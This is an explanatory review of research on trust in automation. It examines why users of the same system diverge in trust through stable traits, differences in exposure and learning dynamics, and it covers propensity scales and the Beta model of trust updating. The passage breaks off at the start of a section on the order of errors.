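# Why people who use the same automated system come to trust it differently: stable traits and the dynamics of experience

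## What it means for trust to diverge under an identical system

Researchers in the field of trust in automation, which combines psychology and engineering, study how people come to trust or distrust machines that do some of their work. One of their standard laboratory tasks is a simulated pasteurization plant, where a person can leave a pump to an automatic controller or work it by hand. Suppose two operators of that plant receive the same instructions and the same controller, with the same rate of faults. After a few sessions, one leaves the controller running all the time and the other has switched it off.

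Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in Automation*, describes how this could happen. A small difference in the two people's readiness to trust the machine leads one to engage it and the other to take manual control. Use may then raise the first operator's trust considerably, while the second operator's trust declines. Lee and See connect this account to experiments that Lee and Neville Moray published in 1994, and suggest that this kind of process may explain the large differences between individuals in such studies.

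Either operator could be making a mistake. Lee and See describe Airbus A320 pilots who trusted the autopilot and failed to intervene even as it crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who let a malfunctioning navigation system take them off course for 24 hours. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Researchers call relying too much on automation "misuse" and neglecting it "disuse". Parasuraman and Riley, whose 1997 review established both terms, gave "large individual differences" as one reason it was hard to predict who would use a given machine.

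### Trust, reliance, reliability and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) point out in *Measurement of Trust in Automation* that trust plays no role when a person is certain how the machine will perform or has nothing at stake.

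Reliance is a behaviour, the act of using the system or following its advice. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a scheme from the social psychologists Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this scheme, so other factors can affect whether it leads to reliance. An operator may trust the controller but lack the time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

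The most important of these other influences is self-confidence, a person's belief in their own ability to do the task without the system. Suppose one operator rates her trust in the pump controller at 7 out of 10 and her own skill at 9, while a second rates the controller at 5 and himself at 3. If each goes with whichever they rate higher, she works by hand and he leaves the machine on, although she trusts it more than he does. Self-confidence can have this effect even when it is inaccurate. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated aid that was modelled on their own performance and did exactly as well.

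Measurements support the distinction between trust and dependence. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that recorded both how much people said they trusted an automated system and how much they depended on it. The average correlation across people was quite low, so the more trusting members of a group were not reliably the heavier users. In experiments that raised the machine's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found the same gap among 17 military aviators who managed four simulated cockpit tasks with optional automation. A questionnaire on general readiness to trust technology predicted how much trust the aviators reported in this system, but neither the questionnaire nor their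 reported trust predicted how much they used it. With only 17 participants, that null result is weak evidence alone, but it is consistent with the larger review.

So the two operators at the pasteurization plant may differ in trust, in self-confidence, or only in how busy they are. Their behaviour shows that their reliance on the system has diverged, but someone has to ask them to find out whether their trust has diverged too.

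A system's reliability is the share of occasions on which it performs correctly. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and that reliability, though Lee and See refer more broadly to the system's capabilities. Trust that is too high for the system is overtrust, and trust that is too low is distrust. If two people do the same job with the same system in the same conditions but trust it to different degrees, at most one of them can be well calibrated. Researchers can establish that the two people differ more easily than they can establish who is right, because a trust rating of 7 out of 10 is not a forecast that the system will be right 70% of the time.

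### Three layers where differences can arise

Researchers usually classify these differences using Hoff and Bashir's *Trust in Automation* (2015), a later review with the same short title as Lee and See's. It covers 127 eligible experiments, from 101 papers published between January 2002 and June 2013, in which people worked with an automated system towards a goal. The review sorts the sources of variability in trust into three layers.

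Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, which exists before any contact with a particular system. *Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of the driving research, lists age, gender, culture and personality among the influences on dispositional trust. Researchers usually call this tendency trust propensity when they measure it with a questionnaire.

Situational trust depends on the circumstances at the time. The same driver may trust the same automated car on a dry, empty road but not while it overtakes in rain. In *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023) also count the person's mental load and mood as part of the situation, and warn that such variables can change quickly and are difficult to observe.

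Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the particular system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* explains that Hoff and Bashir divide it further into an initial part, which exists before the first interaction, and a dynamic part, which forms during use. The initial part can come from the system's reputation or from experience with something similar. It is simpler to use "initial trust" for a person's trust in a particular system before using it, whatever mix of disposition and hearsay produced it, and "learned trust" only for trust that follows experience.

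Hoff and Bashir's scheme is better at locating a difference in trust than at explaining it. Suppose the two operators have the same disposition, work in the same conditions and still trust the system differently after a week. The scheme places this difference in the learned layer, but it could have arisen because the operators saw different things or because they drew different conclusions from the same things.

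### The same system is not the same experience

A machine's reliability affects a person's trust through exposure, meaning the successes and failures that the person observes. Two people can use the same system and have very different exposure to it.

Chance alone guarantees some of this divergence. If a machine is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, about one user in nine will see no errors in the first ten uses, and about one in eight will see four or more. The machine will look perfect to the first group and at most 60% accurate to the second. The gap narrows with more use, and after 100 uses nearly all users will have seen between 12 and 28 errors. But a user who decides how much to trust the machine after ten uses is relying on a very noisy sample.

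When reliability changes, as it does when engineers repair a fault or update the software, users' experiences differ by when they started as well as by chance. People who joined before and after a repair now use the same system but have different histories with it. Lee and See report evidence that when reliability began low and then improved, trust and reliance stayed lower afterwards, and that trust held up better when reliability started high and fell than when it started low and rose. Two users could therefore see the same total number of errors and end with different trust because the errors came in a different order.

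People also see only part of what a machine does, and how much they see depends on the kind of machine. Users can see the output of an aid that highlights possible targets on a screen even if they ignore it, but they cannot observe how a pump controller performs while it is switched off. An error that a user does not notice is not part of that user's exposure either. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) builds a general model on this point, in which the accuracy of a person's judgment depends on which relevant cues the system makes available and which of them the person detects and uses.

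Two copies of the same product may differ in reliability, because weather or poor maintenance can degrade one and not the other. Software can also change with use. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), which deals with chatbots, notes that a system with persistent memory changes its behaviour over time in response to its user. Two people who started with the same chatbot may, some months later, be judging systems that behave differently, and a difference in their trust might accurately reflect that. Differences in trust are most puzzling when the machine stays the same whoever uses it.

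Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues (2020) came close to removing differences in exposure in *Do you still trust me?*. Over six rounds, 49 students lent money to a partner who ran a virtual maze, collected earnings and promised to pay back the loan with a share of the profit. For some students the partner was a small humanoid robot, and for others it was a person secretly working for the experimenters. In both cases the partner's performance came from a recording. The partner kept its promise for three rounds, paid back too little in the next two, and kept its promise again in the last.

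The students rated their trust after every round, and the statistical analysis used the first five ratings. The intraclass correlation was .57, so 57% of the variation in the ratings came from differences between students and the rest came from changes in each student's ratings over time. On average, trust rose over the first three rounds and dropped sharply at the broken promise, but both the rise and the drop varied from person to person by more than chance would explain.

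Differences in luck cannot explain much of that, since the partner behaved identically towards everyone. Some of the 57% may only reflect answering habits, as some people choose higher numbers than others on any scale. The figure also combines the robot and human partners (the researchers found no significant difference between the two), and a robot that knowingly short-changes its lender is unlike most automation. Still, the result makes it unlikely that differences in exposure fully explain why people's trust diverges.

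### Four sources of divergence and two accounts

There are, then, at least four ways for two users of one machine to end up apart:

- They had different starting points, with one trusting the machine more before either had used it.
- They have different ways of learning, so that the same failure costs one of them more trust than the other.
- They had different luck in which errors they met and when.
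- Their trust fed back into their exposure, because the one who trusted the machine less used it less and saw less of what it could do.

A single measurement cannot tell these apart. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) gives the example of two people who have the same trust at one moment but different trust dynamics, meaning that their trust changes differently from one experience to the next. A survey that day would show no difference between them, but their trust could differ after a week of identical events. Lee and See mention several studies in which some people's trust closely followed changes in the machine's capability while other people's hardly changed.

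The trait account explains divergence by differences between people that existed before they used the system. In its simplest form, it claims that each person has a stable propensity to trust machines, or a standing disposition to check them too little. Lee and See write that individual differences in the propensity to trust also influence how people interpret new information, so the trait account also includes a lasting personal style of learning from failures. On this view, the operator who switched off the pump controller would probably be slow to trust the next machine too.

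The dynamical account explains divergence by what happens to people after they start using the system. In this account, a person's trust depends on its own history and affects what that person sees next. People can therefore end up with very different levels of trust even if they differed little at the start. The system does not have to change either. In the computer simulation in *Modeling trust dynamics in conversational AI*, trust rises and levels off through feedback between use, feelings and perceived performance, even if the system's actual performance stays the same.

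Feedback and luck do not always drive people's trust apart. Renata and Lee (2026), in *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, call a process convergent if it runs to similar endpoints, and contingent if small disturbances send it to different ones. If trust is convergent, the two operators' levels of trust should become similar again as they gain experience, and a lasting gap would need some other explanation, perhaps a trait. If trust is contingent, the gap can last even between people who started out nearly alike. In that case, if the plant were restarted with the same two operators and the controller's first fault fell on the other one's shift, the order of their trust might well be reversed. Under the trait account, the order should stay the same.

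## Trust propensity as a stable trait

If the trait account is right, the two operators at the pasteurization plant differed before either touched the controller, and researchers should be able to measure that difference in advance. The usual candidate is trust propensity, a person's general tendency to trust machines. To explain a lasting gap in trust, propensity would have to stay much the same over time and keep affecting trust after a person has watched the machine work. To explain why one operator switched the controller off, it would also have to affect behaviour. The evidence that propensity affects early trust is much better than the evidence that it has a lasting effect or changes how much people use a machine.

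### How researchers measure propensity

Researchers measure propensity with short questionnaires. One common scale, by the psychologist Stephanie Merritt, has six statements, including "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to" and one expressing a general distrust of machines. Respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 5, and totals run from 6 (least trusting) to 30. Hass gave the scale to 349 students in *Can I Get a Second Opinion?* (2019). The average was just under 22 and the standard deviation just under 5. Most leaned towards trusting machines, but a fair number were sceptical.

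What trust questions measure depends on their timing as well as their wording. Merritt and Ilgen (2008) asked people the same six trust questions at different times in one experiment. Answers from before people used the machine reflected a general disposition, while later answers reflected their history with it, and the two sets of answers related differently to other variables. A researcher who measures "propensity" after a session with a faulty machine is therefore partly measuring how the faults affected trust.

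It is less clear that different scales measure the same trait. Hass also used a twelve-item checklist on trust in automation and questions about specific cases such as computer-aided surgery. Scores on these two measures correlated at .42 in the first group of students and at .00 in a second group of 244. The average checklist score was also about 12 points lower in the second group, which makes a problem with scoring or administration more likely than a real difference in how the two groups thought about machines. Still, the discrepancy is a reason not to rely heavily on any single correlation with a trait score.

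### How propensity could affect trust

The simplest possibility is that propensity only sets initial trust, so its influence should fade with experience. Suppose one user expects a new machine to be right 90% of the time and another expects 50%, and each holds that expectation as firmly as if it rested on ten earlier uses. The machine is actually right 80% of the time. After ten uses with eight successes, the first user's estimate is 17 out of 20, or 85%, and the second's is 13 out of 20, or 65%, so the gap has halved. After 90 uses in total, with 72 successes, the estimates are 81% and 77%.

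Researchers expect propensity to matter most when evidence is scarce. *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) cites research on trust between people in which propensity had its strongest effect when people had little other information. It also describes a similar pattern in Merritt and Ilgen's experiment, where disposition and extraversion were related to trust in the machine mainly in the early stages.

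Propensity could have a more lasting effect if it also changes how people interpret what the machine does. Suppose it is unclear in one use out of ten whether the machine was right, and a trusting user counts those cases as successes while a sceptic counts them as failures. Their estimates of the machine's reliability will then settle ten percentage points apart. Even a weak trait can therefore keep two people's estimates apart indefinitely if it affects interpretation, but not if it affects only their starting points.

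### Different perceptions of the same machine

Merritt and Ilgen tested whether people perceive the same machine differently. They had 255 students check X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid. The students decided whether to clear each bag or pull it for a search, chose when to use the aid, and rated its characteristics and their trust in it. The experimenters controlled how the aid behaved, so they could compare its actual characteristics with the students' ratings.

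Students perceived the machine differently even when its actual characteristics were the same, and these perceptions varied with measured differences between the students. Perceptions accounted for 52% of the variance in trust beyond what the machine's actual characteristics explained. They also mediated the effect of those characteristics, so a better machine gained more trust to the extent that students saw it as better.

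The 52% is the share of trust attributed to the students' perceptions of the machine, not to their personalities. Those perceptions could differ for many reasons besides propensity, such as which errors a student noticed. The students also rated both the machine and their trust in it. Someone who has just rated a machine as competent will probably say that they trust it, because the questions overlap and people like to be consistent. So the experiment shows that individual differences can affect perception, but the 52% does not measure the size of that effect.

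There is similar evidence from a more recent system, ChatGPT. *Trust in AI Revisited* describes a statistical model of students' trust in ChatGPT by Karg, Ritz and Asprion (2025). In that model, a student's propensity to trust significantly shaped how trustworthy ChatGPT seemed in its performance, process and purpose. But it is hard to tell from survey answers which came first, because students who had found ChatGPT useful might have become more trusting of machines in general.

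### Expecting machines to be nearly perfect

High expectations could weaken or strengthen a person's reaction to errors. Someone who is sure that a machine is good may dismiss a failure as a fluke. But someone who believes that machines do not make mistakes learns from a single error that this is false, and so may react more strongly than someone who expected one error in five and learns almost nothing from it.

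Psychologists use the term "perfect automation schema" for the belief that automation performs almost flawlessly. They have generally expected people who hold this belief to react more sharply to errors. Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, built a questionnaire with one part measuring high expectations and another measuring all-or-none thinking, the belief that a system is no good at all if it makes one mistake. Gibson, Capiola and colleagues (2023), in *Construction and validation of an updated perfect automation schema (uPAS) scale*, similarly describe the schema as high initial expectations combined with low forgiveness after a failure.

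When Merritt, Unnerstall and colleagues had people work with imperfect automated aids, those who scored high on all-or-none thinking lost more trust after errors. High expectations did not predict the size of the loss, and the two scores were only weakly related. Gallimore and colleagues cite later work in which high expectations went with higher trust in three studies. So a person can expect a great deal of machines and still lose little trust when they fail. All-or-none thinking seems to be a separate characteristic, and it is the better candidate for a lasting difference in how people learn from failures.

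In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation*, Pop and colleagues (2015) had 225 participants search 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid whose reliability varied. People who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to changes in reliability, both increases and decreases, than people who did not.

The more trusting users responded more both when the aid got worse and when it improved, which doesn't fit the idea that they ignore bad news or that their trust collapses at the first error. The sceptics' trust seems to have changed little. This result may look inconsistent with the finding that high expectations did not predict how much trust people lost, but the two experiments used different measures of expectation, and responding to a change in reliability is different from responding to an error.

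Pop and colleagues also removed the difference between the two groups by changing what participants took to be the cause of the aid's errors. They concluded that it helps to attribute errors to something outside the automation. For example, a screener who thinks an aid missed a knife because the bag was badly packed learns something about which bags to check by hand, while one who thinks the aid is simply bad learns only to trust it less. If an explanation can remove the effect of expectancy on learning, then expectancy is not a fixed style of learning that people bring to every machine.

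The finding also complicates the search for a simple link between propensity and trust. If high-expectancy users respond more strongly to both improvement and decline, they should come to trust an improving machine more than others do, and perhaps a worsening one less. The correlation between propensity and trust could then be close to zero in a study that averaged over both kinds of machine, even though the trait affected trust in each.

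### Does propensity still matter after experience?

Miller, Kraus and colleagues (2021), in *More Than a Feeling*, studied how propensity influences trust during people's first encounter with a robot. Their 28 participants watched a short demonstration of a humanoid household robot and rated their initial trust in it. Each participant then stood 3.7 metres away. An operator remotely drove the robot towards them, and they said "stop" when they began to feel uncomfortable. They did this twice and rated their trust after each approach.

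Propensity correlated with initial trust at .42, with trust after the first approach at .40, and with trust after the second at .20, which was no longer statistically significant. People with a higher propensity trusted the robot more before the first approach, and this higher initial trust led to higher trust afterwards. Propensity had no detectable effect on trust after the first approach beyond this indirect one. People with a higher propensity also felt less anxious about meeting the robot, and this difference in anxiety likely accounted for their higher initial trust.

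The correlation should decline in this way if propensity only sets the starting point for trust, but 28 people are too few to establish the decline. In a sample that small, an observed correlation of .20 is compatible with true values from about −.2 to .5, so the apparent decline from .40 could be due to chance. The robot also made no errors, and two short approaches gave people little to learn from.

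Participants in the same experiment also filled in a questionnaire on negative attitudes towards robots, with statements such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions." Scores correlated with trust at −.47 before the first approach, and the correlation did not fade afterwards (−.58 after the first approach and −.57 after the second). The scores were almost unrelated to propensity. Lasting differences between people may well affect learned trust, but they may lie in attitudes towards a particular kind of machine. If so, a general propensity scale would miss most of them.

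*Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) draws on a much larger body of evidence in its meta-analysis of 104 articles on trust in AI. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation between propensity to trust and trust in AI was .25 (95% confidence interval .09 to .41), which corresponds to about 6% of the variance in trust. The estimate is not very firm, since it was one of only three that changed substantially depending on how Yu handled missing data on the reliability of the questionnaires.

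The correlation also varies a lot around the average. Yu's 80% credibility interval, which describes how much the true correlation differs between settings, ran from −.09 to .58. Propensity evidently matters a good deal in some settings and not at all in others. Scarcity of evidence might explain part of that variation, as might the two-way sensitivity that Pop and colleagues found, but the meta-analysis tested neither idea.

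| Factor in Yu's meta-analysis | Average corrected correlation with trust in AI |
|---|---|
| Perceived ability of the AI | .70 |
| Attitude towards technology | .65 |
| Propensity to trust | .25 |
| Performance of the AI | .24 |
| Emotional stability | .11 |
| Agreeableness | .10 |

The correlation of .70 for perceived ability corresponds to 49% of the variance, far more than the 6% for propensity. Merritt and Ilgen found a similar figure, 52%, for perceptions of their luggage screener. The strong result for attitude towards technology also suggests that general propensity may be the wrong trait to measure, although its confidence interval was wide (.37 to .93) and people who answer both sets of questions tend to give consistent answers.

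Across the range of systems that researchers have studied, people's propensity to trust correlated with their trust in the AI about as strongly, on average, as the AI's performance did. This does not mean that propensity matters as much as performance in general, because the size of a performance effect depends on how much the good and bad systems in a study differ.

### Is propensity stable?

Most researchers have assumed that trust propensity is stable, as a trait must be, and have measured it only once. In *A Trait-State Model of Trust Propensity*, van der Werff, Freeney and colleagues (2019) measured it three times in each of two groups of people going through a change at work. They studied trust in other people, so the results apply to machines only by analogy.

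The statistical model divides the variation in people's scores into parts. One part is the trait, a stable difference between people. Another is specific to an occasion, as when a person is more trusting than usual that week. The model separates both from measurement error and from effects specific to individual questions, and it allows for a steady upward or downward trend.

The first group were 195 graduates starting as accountants at one Irish firm. They rated statements such as "Most people can be counted on to do what they say they will do" on their first day, after three months and after a year. Excluding measurement error, only 41% of the variation in their ratings was stable, and the rest changed from one occasion to the next. The average level of trust hardly moved, although individual accountants' trust changed in different directions and without any consistent trend.

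The second group was 247 women returning to work from maternity leave, who answered a different questionnaire one month before their return and one and two months after it. Here 90% of the variation was stable and 10% changed. At least some of the change was real, because the women tended to be less trusting of others on occasions when they felt more mentally drained than usual (a correlation of −.55).

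These figures are too far apart to support a single estimate of how stable propensity is. The accountants were younger than the mothers and were studied for a year rather than about three months, which left more time for change. In addition, the model did not fit the accountants' data well by the usual strict standards, and only 28% of the mothers completed the last survey.

The difference between 41% and 90% matters for the trait account because, in a model of this kind, the stable share is roughly the correlation to expect between people's scores on two occasions if the scores were free of measurement error. At 90%, a propensity score from January would predict the same person's score in March very well. At 41%, many people who scored above average on their first day would be below average a year later, and a first-day score would predict little about trust after a year, even if propensity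 strongly affected trust at every moment.

Trust in people and trust in machines are only weakly related, so it is hard to know which figure is closer to the truth for machines. In Hass's first group of students, scores on a general scale of trust in people correlated at .11 with one measure of trust in automation and at −.14 with another. In the second group, they did not correlate significantly with any of the measures.

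Miller and colleagues work with a theory in which a person's propensity to trust automation develops partly from their earlier experience with technology. If that is right, the two operators may differ on their first day because they have had different experiences with other machines. Someone new to one system has usually had plenty of experience with others. Propensity could then stay stable during an afternoon in the laboratory and still be shaped by experience over a career.

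### Does propensity affect what people do?

The strongest evidence that people's propensity to trust affects their behaviour comes from Merritt and Ilgen, who concluded that knowing users' extraversion and propensity to trust machines could improve predictions of when they would use the automation. Most later studies have not found such a link.

Among the military aviators studied by Ranes and colleagues, for example, general views about machines did not explain when they used the automation. The demands of the moment seem to have driven their use instead. The aviators could switch the automation on themselves or in response to a prompt that appeared when their performance slipped. When they did so unprompted, they used it more for tracking a target and managing resources than for communications or system monitoring. They were more likely to follow a prompt when their mental workload was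 high.

The same study gives a reason to be cautious about that null result. Each trial lasted about five minutes, with automation that was either 70% or 90% reliable, and the aviators used both versions about equally. If their use did not change when the automation failed three times as often, it is not surprising that it did not vary with personality either.

Miller and colleagues also measured behaviour, using the distance at which people stopped the robot. This distance was not clearly related to propensity or to any of the trust ratings, with correlations between −.19 and .26. In Yu's meta-analysis, some personal characteristics were related to attitudes and behaviour in opposite directions. Older people reported slightly less trust in AI than younger people but behaved as if they trusted it slightly more, though the difference between the two kinds of measure was not statistically significant.

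Hass's second study is the most useful of these because it had many more participants and a hundred decisions from each. The 244 students judged whether photographs of skin blemishes showed cancer. For each image, they could decide themselves or let an automated aid decide, and they then saw the correct answer. Hass set the aid to be right 60% of the time, roughly the accuracy of untrained people on the same images, so that neither choice would be obviously better. The students believed their payment depended on how well they did.

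On average, the students handed over a little more than a third of the decisions to the aid. But the standard deviation was 30 percentage points, so some students used the aid for most of the images while others hardly used it. They all had the same aid with the same reliability, so the trait account ought to explain this kind of difference.

Hass measured a long list of traits in advance, including the five main dimensions of personality, willingness to take risks, desire for control, and belief in one's own abilities. None correlated significantly with use of the aid. Extraversion, which had helped to predict use in Merritt and Ilgen's similar task, had a correlation of .06. Some of the traits did predict attitudes. For instance, students who believed that their own actions determine what happens to them expressed more trust in automation. Hass is unlikely to have missed a strong effect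 on use, because a sample of 244 is large enough to detect a correlation of .2 most of the time, and a hundred decisions give a fairly precise measure of each student's behaviour.

Trust measured before the main task predicted use slightly better, with a correlation of .14, which accounts for 2% of the variance. This may still overstate the role of propensity, because the students answered these questions after five practice trials. The trust items from a questionnaire on complacency potential had a correlation of .16 with use.

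The students' average trust fell during the task from 21.9 to 18.0 on the same scale. How much a student trusted the aid beforehand only modestly predicted how much they trusted it at the end (the correlation was .35). Trust at the end was more closely related to how much the student had used the aid (.62), although the students had differed only slightly at the start in ways that predicted their use. Using the aid may have raised some students' trust, or a few early successes may have led them both to trust it and to use it more. Students who reported a strong wish to master the task themselves had also used the aid much less, but Hass asked about this only after the task, when some may have been explaining their own behaviour to themselves.

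## How successes and failures change trust

Some of the change in trust among Hass's students presumably came from watching the aid succeed and fail. Researchers have modeled mathematically how a person's trust changes after each outcome. With such a model, one can calculate which differences between two users should disappear with experience and which should last.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which a person's trust depends on two running totals. The first, a, stands for favourable evidence about the machine, and the second, b, for unfavourable evidence. Trust is the favourable share of the whole:

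trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount, the success weight, to a, and each failure adds a separate fixed amount, the failure weight, to b. The model is named after the Beta distribution, a probability curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose average is a / (a + b).

The model therefore describes each person with four numbers: the starting values of a and b, and the two weights. The ratio of the starting values sets initial trust, and their sum sets how firmly the person holds it. Someone who starts with a = 8 and b = 2 has an initial trust of 0.80, as does someone who starts with a = 80 and b = 20. But if the failure weight is 1, a single failure lowers the first person's trust to 0.73 and the second person's only to 0.79.

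Guo and Yang designed the model to reproduce three regularities from earlier experiments:

- **Continuity:** trust at one moment depends heavily on trust the moment before. In the model, this is because the totals carry over.
- **Stronger effects of failure:** a failure usually changes trust more than a success does. The model allows for this with a failure weight larger than the success weight.
- **Stabilisation:** trust levels off as a person gains experience with the same machine. Each new outcome is a smaller part of a growing total, so it changes trust less.

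For someone who starts at (8, 2) with both weights at 1, a failure on the first use lowers trust by 0.07. The same failure after 80 successes and 20 failures lowers it by less than 0.01.

Older models did not include this last regularity. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set out the equation that Lee and Moray published in 1992, based on data from the simulated pasteurization plant. It calculates trust after each trial as a weighted sum of trust after the previous trial, the plant's performance and any faults on the current and previous trials, plus random noise. The weights never change, so a fault late in the experiment reduces trust as much as an early one. Lee and Moray's data provide little evidence on whether a fault's timing matters, because each operator met only two pump faults in 60 trials.

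### Which differences fade

In the earlier example, which follows the Beta model with all weights at 1, the gap in trust between two users with different expectations shrank with experience. A wider gap shrinks in the same way. Suppose a machine is right 80% of the time and its users see every outcome. One user starts at (8, 2) and the other at (2, 8), and all weights are again 1. After 80 successes and 20 failures, their totals are (88, 22) and (82, 28), and the gap in trust has fallen from 0.60 to about 0.05.

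Now suppose two users start with the same trust, (8, 2), and the same success weight, 1, but one has a failure weight of 2 and the other 4. Even if they see the same outcomes, their trust will diverge once the system fails.

| Difference between the two users | Trust gap before use | After 10 uses | After 100 uses | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values of (8, 2) and (2, 8) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 |
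| Failure weights of 2 and 4 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Guo and Yang's formula for long-run trust explains the contrast. If r is the machine's reliability, s the success weight and f the failure weight, trust settles at

r × s / (r × s + (1 − r) × f)

Long-run trust depends on the failure weight but not on the starting values, which become a negligible part of the totals. At 80% reliability, a failure weight of 2 leads to long-run trust of 0.67, and a weight of 4 leads to 0.50.

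The effect of luck also fades with use. At 80% reliability, the standard deviation of the success rate that users observe falls from 0.13 after 10 uses to 0.04 after 100. In the model, luck makes early trust vary less than the observed success rate, because the starting values dilute the first few outcomes. For users who start at (8, 2) with equal weights, the standard deviation in trust due to luck is about 0.06 after 10 uses.

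When everyone sees every outcome, the effects of initial trust and luck fade, but differences in how people learn from outcomes persist. A trait could therefore cause a lasting difference in two people's trust by affecting how much a failure lowers it, as well as how they interpret unclear outcomes.

Some differences in learning fade, however, because long-run trust depends only on the ratio of the two weights. A person with weights of 10 and 20 learns much faster than a person with weights of 1 and 2, but both end with the same trust. The gap between users also depends on how reliable the machine is. At 95% reliability, the users with failure weights of 2 and 4 would settle at 0.90 and 0.83, about half as far apart as at 80%. If the machine never failed, they would not diverge.

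### Do people weigh failures differently?

Guo and Yang tested the model on ratings from an earlier experiment in which 39 people supervised four simulated drones for 100 trials. Each person steered the drones and looked for threats in their camera images, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. A detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time reported possible threats, and people rated their trust in it after every trial.

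Guo and Yang then predicted each person's ratings. They gave the model the machine's record, data from the other 38 people, the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. They adapted two other models to use the same information, and the errors were 0.101 for Lee and Moray's equation and 0.139 for the other. Their own model's error rose to 0.085 when it received a new rating only every 25 trials, so its accuracy depended partly on regular ratings. It fitted most people well, but not the few whose reported trust swung widely or stayed near zero.

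The failure weight was generally larger than the success weight. There are two problems with reading this difference as a bias against machines that make mistakes, and each person's failure weight as a measure of how unforgiving they are.

Failures can change trust more than successes even when the two have equal weights. For someone at (8, 2), a success then raises trust by 0.02 and a failure lowers it by 0.07. Any trust that has levelled off must behave like this. If a machine succeeds four times for every failure, the average failure has to cancel out four average successes, or trust would keep rising. Researchers who find that failures lower trust more than successes raise it have therefore not necessarily found a bias.

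Second, the model treats a trust rating as a proportion, so its estimate of the failure weight is large when trust settles below the machine's reliability. Someone who rates an 80% reliable machine at 0.67 after long experience will appear to weigh failures twice as heavily as successes, but may simply prefer the middle of rating scales. If each person used only one machine at one level of reliability, lasting differences in answering habits would look just like differences in learning.

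### When the same failure costs different amounts of trust

The Beta model gives every failure the same weight for a given person, but the effect of a failure also depends on how well the person was performing at the time. Yang, Schemanske and Searle showed this in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* by recording people's answers before and after they received advice.

Seventy-five participants studied 150 pictures, spent four minutes on an unrelated memory task, and then tried to recognise the pictures they had seen. On each of 40 trials, they chose between two images, saw which one an automated aid recommended, and made a final choice. They learned whether that choice was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

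| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

Some of these differences reflect outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. When participants had first chosen correctly and the aid then gave bad advice, they lost 5.0 points of trust if they ended up with the wrong answer and 3.7 if they kept the right one. The advice was equally bad in both cases. Participants showed no such bias after good advice, where the difference between 1.9 and 1.6 was well within chance.

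Participants also judged the aid against their own performance, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Good advice raised trust more when the participant's first answer had been wrong (1.9 points) than when it had been right (1.2 points). Bad advice seemed to lower trust more when the first answer had been right (5.0 points) than when it had been wrong (4.2 points), but this difference was only marginally significant (p = .07).

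These effects could lead two people to trust an aid differently even if their personalities and the aid's record were the same. If the averages in the table applied to everyone and the aid gave eight pieces of good advice and two of bad, a user who was always right at first and never switched would gain about 2 points of trust. A user who was always wrong at first and always followed the aid would gain about 7. The more skilled user has less reason to be impressed by the aid and perhaps less need of it.

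After the last trial, trust still differed widely among people who had used equally reliable aids. Its standard deviation was 25.7 points in the 70% group, 17.0 in the 80% group and 15.0 in the 90% group. Everyone in the 70% group had seen 12 failures in 40 trials, so the number of failures cannot explain the spread in that group. If people weigh failures differently, trust should vary more with a less reliable aid, as it did here, but the spread may also have been smaller with the more reliable aids because ratings near the top of the scale have less room to vary.

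Both the aid's reliability and participants' propensity to trust machines predicted their final trust. The regression coefficients were 1.32 for reliability and 0.45 for propensity, but they appear to be unstandardised, meaning that they are in the original units of each variable, so their sizes probably can't be compared directly to judge which mattered more. Average final trust rose from 56.6 in the 70% group to 81.6 in the 90% group, or 1.25 points per percentage point of reliability, which is close to the reliability coefficient. A standardised coefficient would also be very unlikely to exceed 1 here, because reliability and propensity were almost unrelated.

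A fairer comparison accounts for how much each variable varied. Propensity scores had a standard deviation of about 13 points, and a difference of that size went with a difference of about 6 points in final trust. If the three groups were equal in size, reliability had a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, which corresponds to about 11 points of trust. Reliability still had the stronger association with trust, but only by a factor of about two, and that factor depends on the researchers' decision to study aids between 70% and 90% reliable.

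Propensity did not significantly affect how much trust changed after each outcome. This is consistent with the idea that propensity sets initial trust and that 40 trials were too few to erase the difference. But the result does not rule out an effect on learning, because a difference of only 0.15 points per trial would add up to 6 points over 40 trials and would be very hard to detect in a sample of 75.

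### The order of errors

In the Beta model, only the number of successes and failures matters. Two people with the same starting values and weights will have the same trust after 13 successes and one failure, whether the failure came first or last.

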